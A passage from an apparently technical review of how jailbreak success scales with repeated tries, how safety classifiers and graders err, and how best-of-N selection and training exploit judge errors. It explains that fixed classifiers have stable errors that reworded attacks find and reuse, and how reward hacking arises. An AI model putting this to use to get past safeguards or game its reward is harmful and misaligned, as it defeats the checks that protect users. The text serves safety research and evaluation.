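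Without the added text, −ln(ASR) fell roughly as a straight line on logarithmic axes. With it, the curves for mid-sized open models such as Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 32B bent sharply downwards. Halder and colleagues fitted them with

ln(−ln ASR) = −ν ln N − μN + constant.

Here ν corresponds to the exponent b, and the term μN adds an exponential decay that dominates once N is much larger than 1/μ. Both ν and μ tended to increase with the length of the added text. For a stronger OpenAI model, the curve stayed close to a straight line even when the model was under attack.

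Their explanation concerns the safest requests. Let s = 1 − p be the chance that a single answer is safe, and let the highest value of s in the whole population be e^(−μ). Suppose also that the share of requests within a small relative distance ε of this highest value is c × ε^ν. Halder and colleagues prove that the unbroken share then behaves, for large N, like

c Γ(ν + 1) e^(−μN) N^(−ν).

If some requests come arbitrarily close to perfect safety, the highest s is 1, μ is zero and the result is the power law of Schaeffer and colleagues. If even the safest request has a real chance of breaking on each try, μ is above zero and the exponential factor eventually dominates. In their measurements on Llama 3.2 3B, s was practically 1 for most requests without an attack. Under attack, the upper end of the range was about 0.9, where a request has only a 0.5% chance of surviving 50 tries.

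This result is consistent with the mixture argument. A strong attack raises p on every request, including the hardest, so it leaves no requests with p near zero, and a power law depends on those requests. A developer who relies on a power law measured with weak attacks can therefore badly underestimate how quickly a stronger attack would break the remaining requests.

Halder and colleagues also derive both regimes from a model borrowed from the physics of disordered magnets. The model represents a text as a string of units that each point up or down. Unsafe answers form one cluster of low-energy configurations, and an attack is a magnetic field that pulls the text towards that cluster. A weak field gives a power law, and a strong one gives exponential growth. The model agrees qualitatively with real language models, and the theorem about the safest requests doesn't depend on the physics.

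The numerical precision of their code ran out at an unbroken share of about one in a thousand, so the ends of the steepest curves carry no information. Their scaling experiments centre on open models whose makers trained them in different ways, so we can't tell from the comparison which kind of training leads to which curve. They tested no additional defences. The fit also has one more adjustable number than a power law, so it will match almost any curve at least as well as a power law does.

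### A drifting exponent

In *Escaping Alignment* (September 2026), Marco Biroli challenges both the fixed exponent and the usual reading of the crossover. He treats each request as having a barrier that a try must get over. Part of the barrier is the same for every variation of the request, and part depends on the variation. Averaged over variations, the barrier of a request is E = −ln(p). Across requests, E approximately follows a bell curve, so p is approximately log-normal.

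A log-normal distribution has fewer items very close to zero than any power law would require, so by the converse theorem the curve can't be a power law in the long run. Its slope keeps getting steeper as N grows. The standard deviation of E, σ, measures how much difficulty varies between requests. According to Biroli's formula, each tenfold increase in tries eventually adds about 2.3/σ² to the exponent. He estimates σ at 1.76 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which gives an increase of roughly 0.7. If σ were 4, the increase would be only about 0.14, and the curve would look much like a straight line over a limited range.

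Biroli tested five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, mainly on requests from AdvBench. He made most of his variations by adding random noise to the model's internal representation of the text, which an outside attacker couldn't do. But he reports that the structure also holds for changes to the characters. He fitted his law to results from up to 100 variations per request and compared its forecasts with a separate run of 10,000.

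On the two Qwen models he examined most closely, his forecast of the unbroken share was typically off by a factor of about 1.2. A Beta fit like Feng and colleagues' was off by a factor of about 1.7 on the smaller model and 1.9 on the larger. His law also did better when he fitted it to half of the requests and predicted the other half. A straight power law did worse than the Beta fit and could be off by a factor of up to 20, depending on the model and grader.

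These errors are ratios, while Feng and colleagues report theirs in percentage points, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other. When 99.8% of requests have broken, a forecast of 99.9% is wrong by a factor of two in the unbroken share but by only 0.1 percentage points in the success rate. On the smaller Qwen model, the log-normal and Beta forecasts agree up to about 300 tries and differ only where the unbroken share is below one in a thousand. With 400 requests, that is less than half a request on average.

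Biroli also measured the exponent directly. It rose from 0.1 at two tries to more than 2 at between 100 and 1,000 tries. It showed no sign of levelling off, which counts against a Beta distribution. The rise from 0.1 alone would not, because he calculates the exponent from the unbroken share, which starts near 100% and hardly falls at first under any law. In the Beta example above, an exponent calculated this way also starts near zero, but it reaches 0.23 at 100 tries and then settles at 0.3.

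Biroli argues that the crossover to exponential growth can come from having too few requests. Once every request except the hardest has almost certainly broken, the curve follows that one alone and falls exponentially, as any single request does. With one of his graders, this happened at around 100 tries for the smaller Qwen model. To test this explanation, he drew random subsets of the requests. Each subset's curve followed his law until its hardest request dominated. This happened later in larger subsets, which would not be the case if the crossover were a property of the model.

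Biroli's test is good, but he ran it on his own attack, not on the texts that Halder and colleagues used. It therefore shows that a small benchmark can produce a crossover, but not that theirs did, and Biroli says only that their crossover is "consistent with" an effect of this kind. Under a strong attack, the lowest p in the whole population may well be about 10%, and then the exponential fall would persist however many requests one tested. Repeating their experiment with several sizes of benchmark would show whether the small benchmark caused the crossover.

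The grading is a more serious weakness. Biroli's main grader flagged 4.4% of the answers as harmful, and a stricter one flagged 0.3%. In a blind check, people agreed with only 14% of the main grader's flags on the smaller model, compared with 79% of the stricter one's. Much of the main curve therefore measures how often the grader flagged harmless answers. Biroli's forecasts worked about equally well with either grader and when he required both to agree, so the shape of the curve may not depend much on what counts as harm. He did not test leading commercial models, because their terms of service forbid it, and his main results come from a single set of English requests.

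The older measurements allow a rough check on how far his law generalizes. We can fit a power law and a log-normal law through the 2024 success rates that Hughes and colleagues published for 100 and 1,000 tries, then see which comes closer to the rate at 10,000.

| Model | Measured at 10,000 tries | Power law | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49.7% | 51% | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.0% | 78% | 81% |
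| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 88% | 91% |

The power law comes closer than the log-normal law on these three models and the other three in that table, though only narrowly on GPT-4o-mini. The log-normal law needs a σ of about 3 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, much wider than the spread in any of Biroli's models. Its curve then bends only a little, but still too much. The comparison isn't quite fair to the log-normal law, though, because the bootstrapping flattens the published curves towards the end.

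The evidence on the curve's shape is mixed. A fixed exponent fits the leading models of 2024 well up to 10,000 tries, while a drifting exponent fits small open models better. Tested forecasts extend ten times beyond the data for commercial models and a hundred times beyond it for small open ones. Within that range, the choice of law usually changes the predicted success rate by a few percentage points. Further out, the laws diverge, and they omit a possibility that matters more than which law is used.

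### Requests that may never break

All these power laws and log-normal laws imply that every request breaks eventually. This comes from their assumptions, not from the data. Beta and log-normal distributions give every request a p above zero by construction, and the converse theorem of Schaeffer and colleagues assumes that no block of requests has a p of exactly zero. The general formula of Halder and colleagues allows such a block. If μ and ν are both zero, it reduces to a constant c, the share of requests that never break.

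If such a block exists, the success rate climbs towards a ceiling below 100%. The obvious way to look for one is to examine the requests that no try has broken. Under Biroli's stricter grading, up to 43 of the 400 requests remained unbroken after 10,000 tries each.

What a run of failures can show about p follows from the formula for a single item. If n tries have all failed, the largest p that remains reasonably plausible is the one at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

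(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

With 95% confidence, then, p is below about 3/n. Ten thousand failures in a row put p below about 3 in 10,000, but they aren't enough to distinguish a p of 1 in 10 million from a p of zero. Over 10 million further tries, the chance of at least one success would be 63% if p were 1 in 10 million and zero if p were zero.

Even this bound is too generous for requests picked out after seeing the results, because the 95% applies to a request chosen before testing. If all 400 requests had a p of exactly 3 in 10,000, about 20 of them would survive 10,000 tries by luck. Someone who applied the rule to only those 20 would wrongly conclude that each has a p below 3 in 10,000.

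Fitting a curve to the success rates doesn't show whether every request would eventually be answered, as the figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet illustrate. A power law passes through its success rates at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tries and implies that every request would be. But a curve with a ceiling matches the same three figures to within a fraction of a point. It assumes that 12% of the requests have a p of zero and that p is log-normal over the rest, with a median of about 0.4% and a σ of 3.4. The close match is weak evidence for this curve, because it has three adjustable parameters. At 220,000 tries per request, the power law gives 90% and the curve with a ceiling gives about 86%. At a billion, they give 99% and 88%. The difference matters a great deal to an attacker who wants one particular request answered, but 10,000 tries on each of 159 requests aren't enough to determine which curve is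 right.

No number of failures can prove that p is zero, though a single success proves that it is above zero. Proving that p is zero requires knowing how the judge works, as we can from the rules of a proof checker. Training a model to refuse does not guarantee that p is zero. A language model that samples its words without excluding the unlikely ones gives every possible answer some probability, so p is never exactly zero. It can still be too small to detect in any practical number of tries.

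## Noisy verdicts and stable errors in machine judges

A single success proves that p is above zero, but it doesn't show whether the attacker has found something that will work again. That depends on what kind of mistake the judge made. We can write the score that a judge gives a candidate as

score = true quality + stable error + verdict noise,

and assume that the judge accepts the candidate if the score reaches a pass mark. Only the noise changes when the judge evaluates the same candidate again. For a model trained to refuse, the score is its readiness to answer. Every readable variation of a harmful request asks for the same thing and should get the same refusal. True quality is therefore constant across the variations, and any difference in how they fare is error.

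### The chance of passing twice

Let r be the chance that the judge accepts one particular variation each time somebody submits it. The single-try probability p is the average of r over all the variations. A variation with twice the r of another is twice as likely to be the one that ends the search, so the chance that a successful variation will pass a second time is

(average of r²) / (average of r).

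For the two extremes described at the start, this gives 1% when a p of 1% comes from luck alone and 100% when it comes from stable error alone.

Most judges presumably fall somewhere in between. Suppose stable error and verdict noise are both normally distributed and p is again 1%. If stable error accounts for half of the variance, a successful variation passes again only 13% of the time. If it accounts for nine-tenths, the variation still passes again only 54% of the time. This is because the variations that pass tend to be those that the noise happened to help, and the noise is different on the next try. Stable error can therefore contribute a lot to a pass that usually fails to repeat. To tell whether it does, we have to compare the repeat rate with p, not with 100%.

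If a variation passes because of a stable error in the judge, an attacker can reuse or share it, and a training process can teach a model to produce more like it. A variation that passes by chance is of little use for either purpose.

### Retrying successful jailbreaks

Hughes and colleagues resubmitted each successful prompt 100 times. At temperature 1, where a model samples words according to its own probabilities, text prompts worked again about 30% of the time, compared with 25% for image prompts and 15% for audio prompts. (The paper's introduction gives a repeat rate of about 20%, but the text rates it lists for six models average 29%.) Text prompts worked again most often on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 46%, and least often on Gemini 1.5 Pro, at 15%.

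"Best-of-N Jailbreaking" concludes that the method exploits randomness in the system and doesn't discover reliable patterns. Comparing p, the rate at which successful variations succeed again, with the success rate of fresh variations suggests that this is only half right. If luck alone had let the successful variations through, they would do no better than fresh ones. Extending the fitted power laws back to a single try gives fresh variations a success rate of about 4% on Sonnet and 0.1% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, or about 5% and 0.2% counting only the requests that eventually succeeded. Variations that had already succeeded once did roughly nine times better than those last rates on Sonnet and seventy times better on Gemini. The single-try rates are rough because the fits ignore the first few tries, but the gap is large.

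At temperature 0, which removes most of the verdict noise, the prompts tended to work either almost every time or almost never. On average, successful prompts worked again 52% of the time on Sonnet and 15% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Pro. So roughly half of the successful variations on Sonnet, and one in seven on Gemini, had hit a stable error strong enough to make a harmful answer the model's default, while the rest had succeeded partly by chance.

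Stable errors also explain why randomly varying the prompt, unlike repeating it unchanged, still worked on most models at temperature 0. Rounding and the way providers distribute the computation leave some randomness even at that setting, but too little to account for much of the success.

These errors seem to be specific to individual strings of text. Hughes and colleagues found no significant relation between the changes that worked and the content of the request. They also showed models lists of successful and unsuccessful variations, and the models couldn't describe a difference. An attacker who finds a working variation can reuse it, but probably learns little about how to find another.

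The difficulty of a request is similar across models. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by the number of tries each took to break. The rankings for different models usually had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 would mean an identical order. Repeat runs on GPT-4o-mini had correlations of 0.78 and 0.86, so the rankings for two different models were nearly as similar as those from two runs on the same model. Correlations between the model with circuit breaking and the others were lower, at 0.3 to 0.5. A second model from another company is therefore only a partly independent check, since requests that easily get past the first model tend to get past the second easily too.

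### Redrawn and fixed verdicts

A developer can choose how noisy a safeguard's verdicts are. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared safeguards that differ in this respect. One, SAGE, instructs a model to assess each request for harm before answering it, within a single response. The model samples that response, so each new try also resamples the safety verdict. Another, Llama Guard 3, is a separate classifier that screens the request first and should give the same verdict whenever it receives the same text.

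Zhang and colleagues tested both on 100 HarmBench requests, with 100 tries at each and an identical prompt on every try. These are the results with Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, behind the safeguard:

| Safeguard | Single tries stopped | Requests lost within 100 tries | Requests lost if all tries were identical and independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-check, verdict redrawn | 99.8% | 12 | about 21 |
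| Separate classifier, verdict fixed | 95.6% | 10 | about 99 |

A try counts as "stopped" here if it produced no harmful answer, even if the safeguard let it through and the model then declined. The classifier itself blocked 92.5% of tries. The self-check has no blocking message, so all its refusals come from the model. The two percentages describe whole systems, so they don't show which safeguard is better at recognizing harm.

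We calculated the last column ourselves, using the unrounded stopping rate of 99.77% for the self-check; the rounded rate would give 18 instead of 21. A single try got past the classifier 4.4% of the time, so if its failures had been spread evenly, nearly every request would have got past it at least once in 100 tries, but only ten did. About 444 of the 10,000 tries succeeded, an average of 44 for each of those ten requests. The self-check let through only about 23 tries, roughly two for each request that got past it.

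An attacker who got past the classifier could therefore expect the same prompt to work again, while getting past the self-check was mostly luck. The difference between 12 and 10 is too small to show which safeguard fails on more requests. But a developer looking only at single tries would have thought the self-check about twenty times safer.

The classifier must have changed its verdict on some of the ten lost prompts, though. If it had always passed them, it would have passed at least 1,000 tries, but it passed only about 746.

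For a more direct measure of the effect of redrawing, Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with the model at temperature 0. They added SelfDefend, in which a separate language model, already at temperature 0, judges whether the request is harmful. The table gives the number of requests lost at temperature 1 and then at temperature 0.

| Safeguard | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.3 70B |
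|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 → 83 | 97 → 74 | 98 → 86 | 95 → 81 |
| Self-check (SAGE) | 59 → 16 | 12 → 0 | 17 → 1 | 25 → 14 |
| Separate model (SelfDefend) | 21 → 13 | 21 → 17 | 20 → 16 | 18 → 15 |
| Separate classifier (Llama Guard 3) | 9 → 6 | 10 → 9 | 9 → 7 | not tested |

Temperature also affects the model's answers, so the undefended models also lose fewer requests at temperature 0. The self-check's losses fell much more than theirs. On Gemma, all 12 of its losses disappeared at temperature 0, so none reflected a stable error. The contrast with SelfDefend is clear on the three smaller models, but on the 70B model it could be due to chance.

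Redrawing the verdict doesn't always add this much noise. A third safeguard has the protected model screen requests in a separate call. Its losses fell from 58 to 31 on Gemma and from 97 to 77 on Qwen, proportionally much less than SAGE's. Zhang and colleagues therefore blame the merging of screening and answering in one response, and recommend a separate screening call with a deterministic verdict. They didn't measure how much computing time this would take or how many harmless requests it would refuse. It also wouldn't guarantee fewer losses, since on Gemma SelfDefend was more consistent than the self-check but lost more requests.

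A fixed verdict removes most of the benefit of repeating a prompt, but each new wording gives the attacker another chance to find one of the judge's stable errors. In another round on Llama 3.1 8B, attacks got past Llama Guard 3 on 13 of 100 requests when the attacker repeated one prompt and on 57 when the wording changed on every try. For the self-check, the count rose from 67 to 74, a difference that could be due to chance.

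Some kinds of variation work better than others, depending on the classifier. With the same number of distinct texts, paraphrases got past one classifier on 26 fewer requests than random character changes did, and past another on 33 more. Zhang and colleagues also tried standardizing the text before screening to make superficially different versions identical, but this didn't merge any of them.

### Published tests of screening classifiers

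Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent figures on screening classifiers. It reports results for four systems that screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The last is the two-stage system described at the start.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
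|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on questions and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, using the model's internal activity | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to at least six of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. An attack that works on six questions is unlikely to have succeeded by luck, so the counts measure stable errors and exclude isolated answers that got through once.

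The counts are also small. If the newest system had been as vulnerable as the oldest, testers would have found between three and four vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. The improvement is plausible, but these counts alone don't establish it. The test questions and the testers' rewards also changed between systems.

For the third system, nobody in the paid testing programme found an attack that got detailed answers to all eight questions. Expert testers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A low success rate per attempt in one group of testers therefore doesn't bound what another group can find.

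Stricter pass marks reduce false acceptances but also cause more refusals of legitimate requests. An earlier version of the classifier system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), withstood an estimated 4,720 hours of attempts to find a single attack that would work across its test questions. But it was impractical because it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. Much of the later work went into keeping the protection while refusing far less.

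One way to do this is to combine judges whose stable errors differ. Cunningham and colleagues found that a check on the model's internal activity and an external classifier disagreed more in how they ranked attacks than two external classifiers did. Averaging the scores of the check and the classifier stopped more attacks than using either alone. However, the test used about 7,000 previously recorded exchanges, so nobody was searching for inputs that would fool both at once, as an attacker facing the combined system would.

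### Errors by the grader

Researchers who measure attacks rely on another fixed judge, the grader that decides whether an answer is harmful. Its false positives accumulate with N just as the model's false acceptances do. If a model never gives a harmful answer but the grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, the measured attack success rate is about 10% after 100 tries, 63% after 1,000, and nearly 100% after 10,000. If the grader's error rate varies across requests, the false successes can follow a power law for the reason given in the previous section, so a smooth curve is not evidence that the successes are real.

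Hughes and colleagues guarded against grader errors better than most. In addition to human review, they discarded flagged answers that were 50 words or shorter or that barely differed from the request. The grader's remaining mistakes probably lowered their published success rates, because they ended some searches early. In studies that rely on automatic grading alone, such mistakes raise the success rate instead.

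*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows how serious judge errors can be. Its dataset contains 6,642 answers from four open models under several kinds of attack. One automatic grader had flagged every answer as harmful, and each also has human labels. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other graders often did little better than chance.

This result doesn't show that graders are useless on ordinary answers, because the dataset leaves out all the plain refusals that a grader would easily recognize and keeps only harmless answers that one had already wrongly flagged. But a search that stops at the first flagged answer selects in the same way, so the result is a reason for caution about best-of-N experiments. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest success rate of any attack, but it came last once the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged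 answers that people also considered harmful.

That correction suits a search that stops at the first flagged answer. If several answers to the same request have been flagged, the chance that at least one is harmful is higher, so *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting more than one. This helps only to the extent that the grader's mistakes on those answers are independent, because a grader that consistently misclassifies one kind of harmless answer will flag it every time.

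Adding more graders has a similar limit. On some requests the four graders agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. When three of them misjudged an answer, the fourth was also much less accurate than usual, so the graders shared part of their stable error.

Small disagreements about single answers can also become large ones after many tries. Zhang and colleagues had two automatic graders assess the same 310,000 responses, and the graders agreed on 87.6% of them. Yet for some combinations of attack and safeguard, their counts of requests broken within 100 tries differed by as much as 58 out of 100. The counts also depend on the standard for harm. In one round against the self-check on Gemma, 15 requests counted as broken, but only one had produced an answer with specifics someone could act on.

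## Choosing the highest-scored of N candidates

When the judge picks the highest-scored of N candidates, a flawed answer has to outscore every sound one to be selected, whereas it only has to reach the pass mark when sampling stops at the first accepted answer. Drawing more candidates can help or harm, because the new top scorer may be either sound or flawed.

The risk also depends on N differently when a search stops at the first accepted candidate. On a single programming task, the chance that the accepted program is wrong stays the same however many attempts the search takes. But across tasks, Stroebl and colleagues found that false acceptances became more common as they allowed more attempts, because searches on easy tasks ended early and wrong programs were more likely to pass on the hard tasks that remained. When they counted the harm of a wrong program as four times the benefit of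 a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared. Some weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because too many of their passing programs were wrong.

With top-score selection, the chance of a bad result changes with N even on a single task.

### The divergence of best-of-N

Researchers usually measure selection strength by KL divergence, which compares each answer's probability after selection with its probability before. It is the average, over the answers that selection returns, of the natural logarithm of that ratio, in units called nats. For the best of N candidates it is

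KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N,

which gives 1.4 nats at N = 10, 3.6 at N = 100 and 8.2 at N = 10,000.

The derivation replaces each answer's score with its percentile u among the model's unselected answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Before selection, every percentile is equally likely, so the density is 1. The highest of N draws has density N u^(N−1), so the logarithm of the ratio of the new density to the old is ln N + (N − 1) ln u. The average of ln u over the winners is −1/N, which gives the formula. Since the new density never exceeds N, best-of-N can't make any answer more than N times as likely as it was before selection.

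The formula requires independent samples and scores that never tie. With ties, it gives only an upper bound. If a model has only two possible answers, both equally likely, the divergence can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.7 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N grows. The score must also depend only on the answer. If the judge's scores are pure verdict noise, the selected candidate is random and the true divergence is zero.

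The formula doesn't depend on the judge's accuracy, so a judge that always prefers the worst answer produces the same divergence as a perfect one.

### A rare exploit

Suppose that a fraction e = 0.0001 of the candidates for a prompt exploits a stable error in the judge, and that these exploits always get the highest score. The winner is then an exploit whenever the sample contains at least one, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − e)^N. Now suppose instead that the exploits score very well, but one in a thousand sound answers scores higher.

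| N | KL divergence (nats) | Winner is an exploit, if exploits always score highest | Winner is an exploit, if 0.1% of sound answers beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 9.5% | 3.5% |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 63% | 0.003% |

Up to N = 100, it hardly matters which kind of exploit the judge has. At N = 10,000, the first kind is usually selected, but the second almost never is, because the sample contains about ten sound answers that score higher.

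A developer can also train the model on the judge's scores. A model trained to give only exploits, in the same proportions as before, makes each one 10,000 times as likely. Its divergence from the starting model is ln(10,000), or about 9.2 nats, only one nat more than best-of-10,000. A model that gives an exploit 63% of the time and otherwise answers as before needs only about 5.2 nats. Best-of-10,000 reaches 8.2 nats for the same rate of exploits because it also favours higher-scoring sound answers. Two procedures with the same divergence can therefore exploit a judge to very different degrees.

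### Best-of-N compared with reinforcement learning

In theory, best-of-N is closely related to training with a KL penalty. For a given divergence from the original model, the highest expected score comes from multiplying the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. This is called exponential tilting, and it is the ideal solution of the usual KL-penalized training objective. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied a variant of best-of-N that draws N at random from a Poisson distribution. Assuming evenly distributed scores, its divergence was within 0.007 nats of the tilted model's at the same expected score.

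*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared best-of-N with reinforcement learning and found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence, both to improve the answers and to over-optimize them. The divergence of best-of-N grows with the logarithm of N, while in reinforcement learning without a divergence penalty it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Training can also add divergence by changing the model in ways unrelated to the score. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence shouldn't be used to compare the strength of different methods. The two methods looked more alike at equal scores from the judge, though reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher true quality.

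Training can also reach answers that best-of-N almost never returns. If only one answer in a billion is an exploit, best-of-10,000 returns one at most once in 100,000 prompts. Training has no such cap because each step builds on the last. If partial versions of the exploit also score well, they become common first and make the full version easier to find. A model that always gave the exploit would have a divergence of 20.7 nats from the original model, and training doesn't rule that out without a strong penalty. What a model learns on one prompt can also spread to others, whereas best-of-N leaves the model unchanged and starts afresh on every prompt.

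### Where measured quality peaks

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) contains an early measurement of overoptimization. Cobbe and colleagues trained a language model to estimate whether a solution to a school mathematics problem was correct, then used this verifier to pick the highest-scored of many solutions. The share of problems solved rose as the number of solutions per problem increased to about 400, then began to fall. They suggested that the search was starting to find incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly. They also found that verifiers much smaller than the model writing the solutions still worked well, which suggested to them that the verifier often relied on coarse cues instead of checking the reasoning.

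Gao and colleagues measured the whole curve. Human ratings of so many answers would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the standard of true quality. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its choices and then selected answers by the smaller models' scores. As selection became stronger, true quality rose and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and R as the gain in true quality over the starting model, their fitted formulas are

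best-of-N: R = d(α − βd),

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d).

The constants α and β depend on the judge and the method. Roughly, α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how soon the judge's errors overtake the gains.

The best-of-N formula is a parabola in d. It peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. The decline is very slow in terms of N. If quality peaked at N = 100, the formula would have the gain return to zero at roughly N = 5 million. That value is far outside the data and only illustrates the shape of the curve.

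Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to N = 60,000 and found that the formula still predicted the true quality well. Its constants also changed smoothly with the size of the judge, so the researchers could predict the height of the peak for other sizes. Hughes and colleagues found the same sort of regularity in jailbreaking, though the curve has a different shape.

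Using a model five times as large to write the answers barely changed the point at which true quality peaked. The larger model gained less from selection because its answers were better to start with. Adding a KL penalty during training affected true quality in much the same way as stopping earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

The reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality. But a quadratic in d, which is the form of the best-of-N formula, fitted about equally well, so the data can't show which of the two formulas is right for these methods.

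Gao and colleagues had no simple formula for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If the judge has learned from M comparisons and selection has a divergence of K, they prove that in a simplified model the gain in true quality can't exceed

σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term in the brackets limits even a perfect judge. At the divergence of best-of-10,000 it allows a gain of 4.05 standard deviations, and the highest of 10,000 normal draws does average 3.85. The second term means that once K passes about ln(pM), the judge doesn't know enough for further selection to raise the limit.

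The experiments tested how the peak depends on M, the number of comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the standard and judges of up to 4 billion parameters. M ranged from 600 to 300,000, and the experiments sampled up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts. The peak grew in line with √(ln M), which fitted far better than M or √M, though for the smallest judge the data couldn't separate √(ln M) from ln M. Returns diminish quickly under either fit, and √(ln M) rises by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

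The result was almost the same with exponential tilting in place of best-of-N. But the tilting only reweighted the same 8,192 sampled answers, so it could never return an answer outside that pool. Training an actual model and using human preferences were left for future work.

### Errors that waste selection and errors that reverse it

A judge can make large errors without any decline in quality. Suppose that its score is the true quality plus an independent error, and that both are normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that the expected true quality then rises in a straight line with the score, by a fraction

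Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)]

of each point. If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in score is real. The winner's true quality is about 1.8 standard deviations above average at N = 100 and 2.7 at N = 10,000. Selection wastes half its effort on the judge's errors but never does harm. This holds even if the errors are stable, so a stable error doesn't by itself make strong selection dangerous.

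Quality falls only if the judge's errors are worse among the highest-scored answers. Gao and colleagues think this happens because strong selection favours answers unlike those the judge learned from. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the training data, so the judge keeps rewarding length even when it no longer improves the answer.

Average accuracy is a poor guide to errors of this kind. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-N can get worse once N passes a threshold, even when the judge's mean squared error on the model's ordinary answers is small. In the exploit example, suppose that quality runs from 0 to 1, the exploits have quality 0 but score 1, and the judge scores every other answer correctly. Its mean squared error is then only 0.0001. A test on 1,000 ordinary answers would contain no exploit about 90%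 of the time, and the judge would appear perfect. Yet best-of-10,000 would return an exploit for most prompts.

Huang and colleagues also prove a limit for every method of selection. In the worst case, the result falls short of a good comparison model by at least

¼ √(C × mean squared error),

where C measures how much more often the comparison model gives its answers than the starting model does. If the good answers make up one in a hundred of the samples, C is 100, and with the error above the shortfall is at least 0.025. The limit is fairly mild, so most of the harm in the exploit example comes from taking the top score out of too many candidates. In an experiment on the kind of school problems that Cobbe and colleagues had used, best-of-N again improved accuracy at first and then reduced it.

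Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, dispute part of this analysis. Block co-wrote both papers. They measure success by how often the selected answer beats an ordinary one, and the judge's error by how often it misjudges a random pair. On those measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is as good as any method, but they agree that it remains open to exploitation when N is large. Their measure of error wouldn't reveal the exploit in the example either, since only about one random pair in 5,000 would contain one.

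### One turning point or several

Khalaf and colleagues asked what shapes the curve can take. They assume independent samples and a different score for every answer. Their theorem states that as selection gets stronger, true quality either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. This leaves four regimes:

- quality keeps rising;
- quality rises and then falls, which they call reward hacking;
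- quality falls and then rises;
- quality falls from the start.

The theorem is too broad as stated, because it covers any bounded measure of quality. Where it holds, a developer who has found a peak knows that there isn't a higher one at a larger N. But a judge could rank answers so that half of those below the 90th percentile are correct, all of those from there to the 99.9th, none from there to the 99.9999th, and all above that. Best-of-N would then return a correct answer 55% of the time at N = 1, 95% at N = 30, 1% at N = 10,000 and almost always at N = 10 million, so its accuracy would change direction twice.

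The conclusion holds if average quality, as a function of the judge's score, changes direction at most once. This may well be true of most judges, but checking it at the highest scores requires sampling enough candidates to reach them.

In one test, Khalaf and colleagues used an artificial judge that ranked the bottom 95% of answers correctly and the top 5% in reverse. From around 50 candidates onwards, plain best-of-N was clearly worse than a more cautious rule. They also trained small reward models on a larger reward model's choices and applied them to 800 prompts with 12,600 answers per prompt. Quality also rose and then collapsed in some of these runs.

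### Correct and incorrect answers in the upper tail

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) works out when the decline occurs on problems with a right answer. Best-of-N succeeds if the highest-scoring correct answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose the scores of correct answers are normally distributed with mean μc and standard deviation σc, and those of wrong answers with mean μw and standard deviation σw. The highest of N draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ lies roughly σ√(2 ln N) above the mean. The means therefore determine whether best-of-N succeeds when N is small, and the standard deviations do when N is large.

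If correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, accuracy first rises and then falls towards zero. The two maxima draw level at about

N* = exp[(μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)].

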